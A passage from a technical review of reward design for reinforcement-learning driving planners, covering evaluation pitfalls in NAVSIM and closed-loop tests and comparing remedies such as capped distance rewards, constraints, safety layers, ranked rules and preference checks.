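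The truck example shows how plans that are harmless on their own can together lead to a crash. Suppose a plan speeds the car up from 20 to 22 m/s in half a second, then slows it back to 20 in the next. Carried out in full, it shortens the gap by 1 m. But if a new plan takes over every half-second, starting from the speed just reached and adding another 2 m/s, the car closes the whole 30 m gap in just under four seconds. A controller that only partly followed each speed increase would close the gap more slowly. For Qwen-Drive, the average upward revision was 2.17 m/s with playback and 0.58 m/s with the controller.

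The controller condition is probably closer to a real car, which can't jump to a planned position, and all five planners improved under it. So the reversal isn't evidence that optimisation made the planners worse on the road. But the gain comes from the planner and controller together, so a developer who changes the controller can't assume the gain will remain.

### Do open-loop gains carry over to closed loop?

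*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) seems more reassuring at first. It collects published results for planners that other teams had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. For the eight planners with complete data, the rank correlation between PDMS and the closed-loop driving score is 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both. Among the parts of PDMS, progress has the highest correlation with the closed-loop score (0.83), followed by staying in the drivable area (0.71), TTC (0.59) and avoiding collisions (0.45).

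These numbers are rough because they come from only eight planners. Seven of the eight score between 97.8 and 98.6 on collisions, which leaves little difference to rank them by, so the low figure for that check doesn't mean that collisions matter little. The same is true of comfort, where all eight score at least 99.9, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that failures are rare. A score made of only the two gates and progress ranks the planners as accurately as the full PDMS, so the TTC threshold adds almost nothing to the ranking of leading planners.

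SafeDrive is the clearest mismatch. It has the best results for collisions, drivable area and TTC and ranks third on PDMS, but only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame overcautious driving, which they say leads to penalties for being too slow, but their own data make this doubtful. SafeDrive has the third-highest progress of the eight planners, and two with less progress beat it in closed loop. They also state that the version of Bench2Drive behind these figures reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score.

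The correlation of 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found is compatible with the reversals that Zhu and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues compare the same planner before and after optimisation, while Wang and colleagues compare planners with different networks, sensors and training data. Among such different planners, one that perceives the road better tends to do better on both tests. Wang and colleagues warn that their figure doesn't estimate the relationship within one type of planner.

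*World Engine* (2026) compares planners of a single type. It rebuilds dangerous moments from recorded drives as simulations and uses them to refine a planner already trained by imitation. Its reward covers collisions, drivable area, progress, TTC and comfort. The table shows closed-loop results for different kinds of training data on 288 rare scenes where the original planner was likely to fail. A planner succeeds in a scene if it drives for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. All scores run from 0 to 100.

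| Further training | Open-loop PDMS, ordinary scenes | Success, rare scenes | Progress, rare scenes | Closed-loop PDMS, rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recordings | 87.7 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Replays of synthetic dangerous scenes | 82.6 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Full method, with varied traffic that responds to the car | 89.0 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

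Training on ordinary recordings raised the open-loop score, but the planner failed in about 12 more of the 288 rare scenes. Training on replays raised success by 13.5 points, but progress fell by 30%. A slower car is more likely to get through four seconds without failing, so this looks like the overly cautious driving that safety rewards can encourage. The full method kept both success and progress, so the choice of training scenes can matter as much as the reward.

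*World Engine* describes an LQR controller in its simulator, but Zhu and colleagues report that the released code uses playback. The choice between the two reversed the gains of three planners, so it could also affect the size of the gains in this table.

NAVSIM's official EPDMS test is a partial step towards closed-loop testing. It adds 5,462 synthetic scenes to 450 recorded ones, and in the synthetic scenes the car starts from positions it never reached in the recording. In the open-loop test, the two ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive gained between 0.063 and 0.105 PDMS on the same 450 recorded scenes. In the official test, their EPDMS changed by −0.008, −0.008 and +0.003, none clearly different from zero, while NoRD's EPDMS rose by 0.079. Part of the difference between the two tests may come from the images, because Zhu and colleagues gave the planners computer renderings even for the recorded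 scenes.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared DrivoR, which uses cameras, with planners that don't. In a small set of NAVSIM scenes, DrivoR's lead grew substantially when the test switched from open to closed loop, although the drives were just as short. Open-loop scores can therefore make a planner that can't see the road look more competent than it is.

### A scoring error that rewarded blind driving

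In the most extreme case, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* that a program that drives straight ahead as if the road were empty outscored the human drivers. Across all 12,146 standard scenes, it scored 79.6 out of 100 on EPDMS, compared with 74.0 for the recorded human driving and 67.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner. In the 574 scenes where the vehicle ahead was less than 12 m away and getting closer, the program scored 79.7 and the humans 68.8.

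The cause was a numerical error combined with the filter for human violations. NAVSIM discards a plan's speeds and recalculates them from the positions by solving a system of equations. With certain versions of the software libraries, the solver returned absurd answers, in one case a starting speed of −491 m/s when the correct value was about 12.5 m/s. The simulated car then travelled kilometres off the road.

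The same calculation also put the recorded human path off the road, so the filter changed more than 99.9% of the blind program's results for drivable area, direction and lane keeping from fails to passes. The program even failed the TTC check less often than the human recordings, 5.0% against 11.2%, probably because a car kilometres off the road rarely meets other traffic.

Wei and colleagues confirmed this explanation by changing one thing at a time. When they switched the filter off, the human driving and the blind program both scored close to zero, which exposed the error. When they kept the filter but used other library versions, the human driving scored 98.8 on 450 scenes and the blind program scored 12.5.

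The audit covers one software configuration, and papers rarely give enough detail to show whether they used it. In Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, a planner that receives only the car's own motion has the lowest EPDMS, so their results show no obvious sign of the error. Nobody trained the blind program on the score, so it did not learn to game it. But a planner trained on the faulty score would have had almost no incentive to stay on the road.

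### Exploitation or indifference?

Weaving paths and wrong-way driving can look like tricks for raising the score. One way to check is to remove the behaviour and score the plan again. The score will drop if the behaviour was raising it and stay the same if the behaviour had no effect on it.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test for two behaviours. They smoothed the optimised DiffusionDrive's paths, which removed 70% of the jitter on one set of scenes and 74% on another. PDMS changed by −0.003 and +0.007 respectively, neither of which differs clearly from zero. They also evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's optimised plans, which nearly halved the sharpest change of speed and lowered PDMS by 0.0002. In the wrong-way pairs, the plans on the correct side also score just as well as those on the wrong side.

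So the score seems to have neither rewarded nor penalised these three behaviours. Imitation had probably kept the plans smooth because human driving is smooth, and the score didn't reward keeping them that way. Qwen-Drive fits this explanation, because its reward also favoured staying close to the human path and its jitter rose by only 0.07. An oncoming driver is in the same danger whether or not the score rewards these behaviours, but if it doesn't, a designer doesn't need to search for a hidden way that they raise the score.

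Other cases are less clear. After training, 522 of ReCogDrive-2B's 12,146 open-loop plans moved the car forwards and then backwards within the first second, compared with 14 before. This looks like a trick, but nobody has tested whether removing it lowers the score. TOAD's top-rated paths gained PDMS while their direction compliance fell, which is closer to exploitation. However, the search might have found the same gain on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that training deliberately selected motions the controller would hide.

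### From the simulator to the road

Neither NAVSIM nor the closed-loop tests of Zhu and colleagues can give a crash rate for real driving. The 288 closed-loop scenes were chosen because another planner failed in them, so the 111 road exits in those scenes can't be used to estimate exits per kilometre on ordinary roads. *World Engine* also reports that its simulated images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so they are least reliable when they matter most, as a planner is about to leave the road.

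*World Engine* comes closer to real driving than the other studies. It refined a production system from Huawei that had learned from over 80,000 hours of driving, and ran it in simulations on the car's own computer. In 643 rare scenes where another vehicle cut in, collisions fell by 45.5%, but events with a low TTC fell by only 13.4%. A developer who looked only at TTC would have underestimated the drop in collisions.

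The team then drove about 200 km in Shanghai with each version of the system. The original version needed one safety intervention and the refined version needed none. But 200 km per version is too little driving to show a difference. If both versions needed an intervention every 200 km on average, the refined one would have a 37% chance of needing none over that distance. If refinement had halved that rate, each version would have to drive about 4,800 km before the difference reached twice its standard error. Serious crashes are much rarer than interventions, so comparing crash rates would take far more driving.

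## Which designs keep the early warning and limit gaming?

An uncapped distance term makes a car hang back, while a binary penalty lets it drive right at the limit. To keep the early warning without creating either incentive, designers can limit the reward for distance, turn distance into a constraint, or remove it from the reward and use it elsewhere in the system. Potential-based shaping gives no lasting reward for a safer gap, and early stopping needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy is, so neither is enough alone.

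### Stop paying for distance beyond a cap

Take the distance term that pays 0.02 per metre of margin every second, and stop counting at a margin of 20 m, which is a gap of 30 m:

$$r_{\text{distance}} = 0.02\,\min(m(s),\ 20)$$

| 60-second drive | Progress | Return without the cap | Return with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a 30 m gap | 60 | 84 | 84 |
| Slows to 18 m/s | 54 | 150 | 78 |
| Parks | 0 | 744 | 24 |
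| Follows at 10.1 m throughout | 60 | 60.1 | 60.1 |

Without the cap, no weight makes 30 m the best gap. A car that falls back by one metre at the start loses 0.05 in progress and gains the weight times 60 seconds, so it should fall back if the weight is above 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, and close in if the weight is below that. With the cap, a car that already has a 30 m gap gains nothing by dropping back, whatever the weight. Any weight above 0.0008 then makes 30 m the best gap until the last moments of the drive, when too little time remains for a shorter gap to reduce the reward much.

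Beyond the cap, the distance term is the same at 30 m as at 150 m, so only the progress reward keeps the car from drifting back. The warning starts only at 30 m, but a car doing 20 m/s towards a stationary truck needs 50 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². At 30 m, it has time only for an emergency stop. The cap should therefore depend on speed. With the RSS formula and the parameters used earlier, it would be about 40 m behind a moving truck and 65 m behind a stationary one.

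The parked car still gets a reward of 24. Subtracting 0.4 per second from every drive turns the bonus into a penalty that shrinks to zero at the cap, so the parked car gets a reward of 0. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) uses a reward of this form, with the cap at 1 m. A cap also doesn't address dangers that the measure leaves out, such as a driver behind who brakes too late.

### Constrain instead of weighing

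A designer may find it easier to say how many violations are acceptable than to say how much progress one violation is worth. A *constrained Markov decision process* lets them do this. It keeps the reward and adds a separate *cost*, with a limit κ on the expected total:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa$$

Here *J<sub>R</sub>* is the expected return and *J<sub>C</sub>* the expected cost of policy π. A common way to solve the problem is to give the cost a price λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and adjust it during training:

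1. Improve the policy on the combined reward *r* − λ*c*, with λ held fixed.
2. Drive with the new policy and measure its average cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never let it go under zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \kappa)\right)$$

Then repeat. The step size η sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose, as before, that following the truck at 12 m leads to a violation in 1 of 50 drives, and following at 30 m leads to a violation in 1 of 5,000. Closing up to 12 m adds 0.9 in progress. The designer allows 1 violation in 1,000 drives and sets η to 100. At λ = 0 the car follows at 12 m, so λ rises by 100 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 1.9 per update. After 24 updates λ reaches 45.6, without the designer having to choose that value. The expected penalty for the extra violations at 12 m is then 45.6 × 0.0198 ≈ 0.903, slightly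 more than the 0.9 gained in progress, so the car drops back to 30 m.

Because the car can choose only these two gaps, training then alternates between them. The penalty falls by 0.08 per update while the car keeps 30 m, and after two updates the car returns to 12 m. In the long run it follows at 12 m about 4% of the time, which brings the average to the permitted 1 in 1,000. A policy that can choose any gap may settle between the two, but the example shows a weakness of limits on averages. A car that tailgates in 4% of its drives can satisfy the same constraint as one that is always moderately careful.

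Like a cap, a constraint gives no reward for extra margin once the policy satisfies it, so it removes the incentive to hang back. But it provides an early warning only if the cost is graded. With a cost of 1 per violation, checking whether the policy meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of drives, as with the binary penalty. A policy can also game a bad cost as easily as a bad reward, for example by following at 10.1 m or approaching with a TTC of exactly 2 seconds.

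### Constraints at every step

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, applied constraints to every decision instead of the average. Their method changes how the program estimates the value *Q* of an action. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the program will take the best available action next. Theirs assumes that it will take the best *permitted* one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s',a')\right]$$

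*S*(*s′*) is the set of actions that satisfy the constraints in the next state, and α is the learning rate.

Applying the constraints only after training can give a worse result than applying them during training. In the paper's example, the first branch leads to a reward of 3 through an unsafe state or 1 by a safe path, and the second leads safely to a reward of 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the first branch at 3 and enters it. A filter then blocks the unsafe step, leaving a reward of 1. Constrained Q-learning accounts for the constraint during training, so it chooses the second branch and gets 2.

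Kalweit and colleagues tested the method on motorway lane changes in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The policy chose between keeping its lane and moving left or right, and a conventional controller handled speed and following distance. The reward depended on how close the car was to its desired speed. The constraints required safe lane changes, keeping right when there was room, and at most two lane changes in ten seconds. Across ten training runs, only the constrained policy met every constraint at every step, and it also drove fast. The filter-only policy never changed lanes. Policies with weighted penalties, tested with 50 random settings of the weights, drove either fast with many violations or slowly with few.

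The comparison is somewhat biased towards constraints. The weighted reward penalised every lane change and all time spent outside the right-hand lane, even when the constraints permitted both, so it encouraged different driving from the constraints. All the methods also filtered out unsafe lane changes, so the violations in the comparison concern comfort and keeping right. The paper's "Lagrangian" baseline used fixed penalty weights found by random search instead of adjusting a multiplier during training.

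More recent tests on recorded traffic are less encouraging. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained five constrained algorithms on scenes from Waymo and nuPlan. Each collision or departure from the road added 2 to a scene's cost. The lowest average cost per scene was 1.15 on both datasets. When the simulator replayed the human drivers, the average was 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. The constraints didn't bring violations close to the human level. They may still have reduced them, but the team trained no unconstrained policy for comparison.

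### Score the worst moment of the drive

If a reward sums the margin over a drive, a long stretch with plenty of room can make up for one dangerous moment. Scoring the drive by its smallest margin prevents this. In the truck example, the car that holds 30 m scores 20, and a car that closes to 10.1 m even once scores 0.1. The car that slows to 18 m/s also scores 20 because its margin was smallest at the start, so falling further back doesn't raise its score.

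Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) showed in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* how to learn such a score with ordinary reinforcement learning methods. Let *V*(*s*) be the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. It is either the present margin or the smallest one still to come, whichever is less:

$$V(s) = \min\left(m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right)$$

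This equation has false solutions. If the program starts with an estimate of −100 for every state, and no real margin is that low, both sides equal −100 and the estimate never improves. The paper's remedy is a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,m(s) + \gamma \min\left(m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right)$$

With discounting, the current margin always helps correct the estimate, and repeated updates converge to a single solution. Designers can raise the discount factor γ towards 1 during training to get closer to the undiscounted value.

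The value gives an earlier warning than the margin. Suppose the truck is stationary and the car approaches at 20 m/s. Braking at its maximum of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. If it brakes fully from a gap of 60 m, its margin never falls below 60 − 25 − 10 = 25 m, so the value is 25 m. At a gap of 30 m, the margin is still +20 m, but the value is −5 m because the car can no longer stop before the 10 m limit. The value crosses zero at a gap of 35 m, and the program can learn this from experience without a braking formula. But if the simulated truck never brakes, the program will learn that short gaps behind a moving truck are harmless.

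A parked car scores 20 as well, so worst-margin scoring needs a separate reward for the task. One solution is to choose the action that makes the most progress among those that keep *V* above zero. The minimum is also sensitive to measurement errors, since a single false detection 1 m ahead sets the score for the whole drive.

### Correct the action

A *safety layer* uses distance outside the reward. It checks each action before the car carries it out and changes the action if the result would break a limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, first train a small network on random actions to predict how an action changes a safety signal *c*, which must stay at or below *C*:

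$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's choice μ(*s*) that keeps the predicted signal within its limit. If at most one constraint matters at a time, the answer is a short formula:

$$a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^{\top}\mu(s) + c(s) - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the car must stay at least two seconds behind the truck, so *c* = 2*v* − *d* and *C* = 0. Both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, 40.2 m apart, so *c* = −0.2. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, each m/s² of acceleration raises *c* by about 0.2, so *g* = 0.2. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², then λ = (0.4 − 0.2)/0.04 = 5, and the layer reduces the acceleration to 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1 m/s², which brings *c* to zero.

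A signal that measures only the gap can leave a car too little time to brake. Suppose the limit is 10 m and the car is closing at 5 m/s from 10.3 m. After a 0.1 s step, the gap would be 9.8 m. Acceleration changes the gap by only 0.005 m per m/s² in that time, so keeping the gap at 10 m would take braking at 40 m/s², which no road car can do. Dalal and colleagues recognise the problem of inertia and start correcting a little before the real boundary.

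They tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the layer, none of the ten training runs per task had a violation in its test episodes. They also tried a penalty for coming within a certain distance of a wall, at six different distances. Every setting left many violations, and no single distance worked best across the tasks. In the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target reliably.

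These tasks have fixed walls and simple physics. In traffic, a car may have a truck close ahead and another car close behind, so braking to satisfy one constraint can violate the other. A policy can also constantly drive at the limit and rely on the layer to correct it, which is acceptable only if the limit itself is safe.

### Show the policy its distance, but pay nothing for it

Distance can also be an input to the policy. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five algorithms, each with and without a forecast of the time to the next violation. A second network learned this forecast from the policy's own past drives and gave probabilities for 30 intervals covering the next 60 steps. A favourable forecast did not increase the reward, so the policy had no incentive to produce one for its own sake.

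The table shows the average cost per scene and the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, first without the forecast and then with it. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-PID both use a Lagrange multiplier, but TRPO-PID adjusts it with a more complex feedback rule than the one described above. The remaining three algorithms enforce the limit in other ways.

| Algorithm | Cost, Waymo | Success, Waymo | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
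|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

The cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons, but cost and success both improved in only four. Averaged over the algorithms, the cost fell by 27% on Waymo and rose by 15% on nuPlan. The paper reports statistically significant gains, but its tests compare 1,000 scenes rather than separate training runs. Each algorithm had only four runs, so repeating the experiment could give a different pattern.

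The forecast helped most clearly when the team added noise to the car's simulated laser readings. Even at low noise, the cost of CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10, while the version with the forecast stayed below 3.

The forecast avoids one kind of gaming, but the reward and the cost can still be wrong. The forecast also depends on examples of violations, which become rare as the policy improves.

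### Rank the rules

With a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh any violation. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking the rules instead. Each rule in a *rulebook* measures how badly a drive violates it, and the designer decides which rules take priority. If the ranking is complete, the better of two drives is the one with the smaller violation of the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. The designer can also leave some rules unranked relative to each other.

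Suppose the car's priorities are, in order, avoiding collisions, keeping the 10 m gap, staying within solid lane markings, and making progress. A car that keeps its distance then ranks above one that tailgates, however much time the tailgater saves. If the truck stops suddenly, the car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting it, because the collision rule ranks higher. If all the constraints were equally strict, the car would have no permitted action. Kalweit and colleagues used a small ranking like this, giving safety priority whenever it conflicted with another constraint, but they didn't test what the ranking contributed.

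If the highest-ranked rule uses a graded margin that rewards every extra metre, one more centimetre of distance outweighs any amount of progress, so the car stays still. Ranking collision risk highest has the same effect, since driving always carries more risk than standing still. Each high-ranked rule therefore needs a point at which it counts as satisfied, such as a capped margin or an acceptable level of risk, so that lower-ranked rules can affect what the car does.

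Ranking is also hard to combine with ordinary training, which needs a single number. A designer can imitate a ranking with weights, but if a drive can earn 60 for progress, the penalty for even the smallest breach of the gap rule must exceed 60. Each higher rank must then outweigh everything below it, which leads to the very large penalties under which a beginner learned to stand still. The multiplying gates in PDMS avoid huge weights, but they protect only the rules that designers thought to include, as the wrong-way plans showed.

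### Stay close to human driving

A penalty for departing from human driving may preserve good habits that the reward doesn't specify, as it seems to have done for Qwen-Drive. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) penalise a policy when the probabilities it gives to paths drift from those of the imitation policy it started from. They didn't train a version without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

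A reward for staying close to a recorded human path works poorly on its own. In *HAD*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with several rewards and compared the EPDMS scores. With distance to the human path as the only reinforcement learning reward, the planner scored 62.6, compared with 87.8 when the reward was NAVSIM's combined score. Only 3.9% of the distance-only planner's successive plans were consistent enough to pass the extended comfort check. A path can stay within half a metre of the human one and still zigzag. Adding the distance reward to the combined score also lowered the result, from 87.8 to 86.9.

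### Repair the loopholes that people have found

Lu and colleagues trained on a score from Waymo in which people rate up to three possible paths for each scene. A plan scores well if it is close to a highly rated path. They noticed two ways to exploit the score. It checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the car can do anything in between. It also uses only the best-matching rated path, so a policy can specialise in whichever path is easiest to match.

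For training, they checked the plan at every second from 1 to 5 and averaged over the rated paths. Higher ratings get more weight:

$$w_p = \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}$$

Here *y<sub>p</sub>* is the rating of path *p*, and τ sets how strongly the ratings affect the weights. With τ = 0.3 and two paths rated 9 and 6, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy can't change them by moving towards one path.

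They trained on 338 driving sequences and tested on another 100, always using the original score for the test. The starting policy scored 7.70.

| Training reward | Best score on the 100 test sequences |
|---|---|
| Original score | 7.99 |
| Checks at every second | 7.97 |
| Weighted average of raters, τ = 1 | 8.15 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.13 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.21 |
| Checks at every second, all raters equal | 7.83 |

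Averaging over the raters seems to have helped, as long as better ratings counted for more. The extra checks made no difference by themselves, but the test was unlikely to show one because it still looked only at 3 and 5 seconds and couldn't detect whether the car behaved better in between. The differences are also small, and the team picked the best checkpoint from each training run using the same 100 sequences.

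Another run in the paper shows why separate test scenes matter. A classifier chose one type of manoeuvre for all the sampled paths in a scene. The score kept rising on the training scenes, to 8.16, but fell on the test scenes. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, although ordinary overfitting to 338 sequences would look the same.

Averaging might also create a new loophole. If one rater's path passes an obstacle on the left and another's passes on the right, a path between them could hit the obstacle and still get partial credit from both. Whether a policy could exploit this depends on how quickly the credit falls with distance, and the paper reports no such case.

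### Keep the metrics separate

A combined score can hide information. For example, any plan that leaves the road scores zero on PDMS, whether or not it also comes close to hitting a truck. Yao and colleagues therefore gave their planner a separate output and reward for each metric. They take each metric's results for 25 similar paths, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. If only one path fails, it gets about −4.9 and the others about +0.2, so even a rare failure produces a strong signal.

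This raised EPDMS from 87.8 to 88.6. The share of plans that stayed on the road rose from 96.7% to 97.3% and TTC rose from 97.1 to 97.5, but progress fell from 88.1 to 87.4. Yao and colleagues present separate rewards as a defence against reward hacking, but the metrics in this comparison also served as training rewards. The comparison therefore shows better optimisation of the score, but not what happened to behaviour the score doesn't measure.

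The shortcut for computing rewards may also have a weakness. The method scores 8,192 paths in advance, then during training gives each new path the score of its nearest neighbour among them. This cut training from 64 hours to 14, but a path that clips a kerb could get a full score if the nearest scored path just misses it.

### Learn the reward

A learned reward model can cover criteria that are hard to put into a formula. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score a path from a front camera image. Besides the PDMS metrics, it scores whether the path follows the navigation command and whether it runs a red light or crosses a solid line.

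On 5,000 test samples, the model was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about the drivable area 81.2% of the time. A policy trained on this model could learn to favour paths that the model wrongly labels as safe. Accuracy on legality was higher, at 97.6%, but the reference answers came from a larger language model. That figure therefore measures agreement between the two models, which could both make the same mistake, such as misreading a red light.

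Chen and colleagues then used the model to train a driving policy, which they tested in closed loop on Bench2Drive. The table compares the policy before reinforcement learning with three versions trained on different rewards.

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned version of PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
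| PDMS calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus learned command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned reward raised the driving score about three quarters as much as the rules did, and the two extra scores raised it a little further. But comfort got worse each time the driving score improved, and was down by 73% in the last version. The comfort check in PDMS is so easy to pass that it gave the policy little reason to drive smoothly. Some of the harsh braking may have prevented crashes, and a smoothing test like the one on DiffusionDrive could check whether it did.

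### Check the reward against people's preferences

A designer can look for errors before any training by asking people which of two drives they prefer and checking whether the reward agrees. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, turns the answers into a number from −1 to 1:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

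*P* is the number of pairs on which the reward and the people agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X*<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the number that tie only for the people.

Suppose that, among the four truck drives in the table on capping, people prefer holding 30 m to each of the others, and prefer slowing to 18 m/s to both parking and following at 10.1 m. The capped reward ranks all five of these pairs the same way people do, so it scores 1. The uncapped reward matches only the two pairs that include the tailgating car, so it scores (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. Progress with a binary penalty at 10 m matches three pairs, gets one wrong and ties on one, so it scores 2/√20 ≈ 0.45. This calculation takes a few minutes and would have shown, before any training run, that the uncapped reward ranks parking above both holding 30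 m and slowing to 18 m/s.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people who work with reinforcement learning to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. All 11 saw how their reward scored each pair of example landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors are about 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

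The team also trained reward models to raise a smooth version of the coefficient, and tried them in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. It derived the racing labels from lap times and counts of events such as collisions. When the labels favoured timid driving, the model learned a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with the default 0.5. When they favoured aggressive driving, the penalty fell almost to zero and the cars collided more. These results show that the method can reproduce even a dangerous preference.

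Agreement on a set of pairs doesn't show that the reward ranks other drives correctly. If all the pairs show normal traffic, the uncapped margin can look sensible. The set should therefore include extreme cases, such as a parked car, and the designer should add new drives as the policy changes.

Developers also need some measures that aren't used in training. Bench2Drive's comfort score revealed a decline that the driving score didn't show, and rescoring NAVSIM plans with EPDMS did the same for lane keeping. Once a developer adds such a measure to the reward, it stops being an independent check, and the developer needs another.

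### The designs compared

| Design | Gaming it limits | Gaming it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped distance | Hanging back | Dangers outside the measure; a cap too short for the speed | Calculation for the truck example |
| Constraint | Hanging back; buying violations beyond the limit | Driving just inside the limit; a few bad drives within an average | Kalweit and colleagues met every lane-change constraint; costs in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's tests stayed far above human levels |
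| Worst margin | Hanging back; offsetting one close pass with wide gaps | Parking, unless a task reward is added | Calculation for the truck example |
| Safety layer | Crossing the limit | Driving at the limit; errors in the prediction | No violations in four tasks by Dalal and colleagues, none of them driving |
| Distance as an observation | Collecting reward for margin | Faults in the reward or the cost | Cost fell in 7 of 10 comparisons |
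| Ranked rules | Buying a serious breach with progress | Missing rules; a top rule that is never satisfied | No test of the ranking alone |
| Penalty for leaving human driving | Losing unwritten habits | Human mistakes; jerky paths close to the human one | Distance to the human path scored 62.6 as the only reward |
| Repaired score | Known loopholes | Unknown loopholes | Test score of 8.21 against 7.99 |
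| Separate metrics | Hiding one failure behind another | Anything without a metric | EPDMS of 88.6 against 87.8 |
| Learned reward | Ignoring things that are hard to write down | Mistakes of the reward model | Driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4; comfort fell from 42.9 to 19.2 |
| Preference check | Rewards that rank drives wrongly | Drives that nobody compared | 63% against 20% success in a study of 11 people |

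Designers can combine many of these methods. For the truck, the cost could be the shortfall below the RSS distance, which shrinks as the gap grows and reaches zero once the gap is safe. A constraint would limit that cost while the reward encourages progress, and designers could keep hard braking by the driver behind out of training and use it to test the policy. But if a safety layer corrects every dangerous action and the designer measures the cost only afterwards, the cost stays at zero and the policy never learns that its own choices were dangerous. Counting the size of each correction as a cost would restore that signal.
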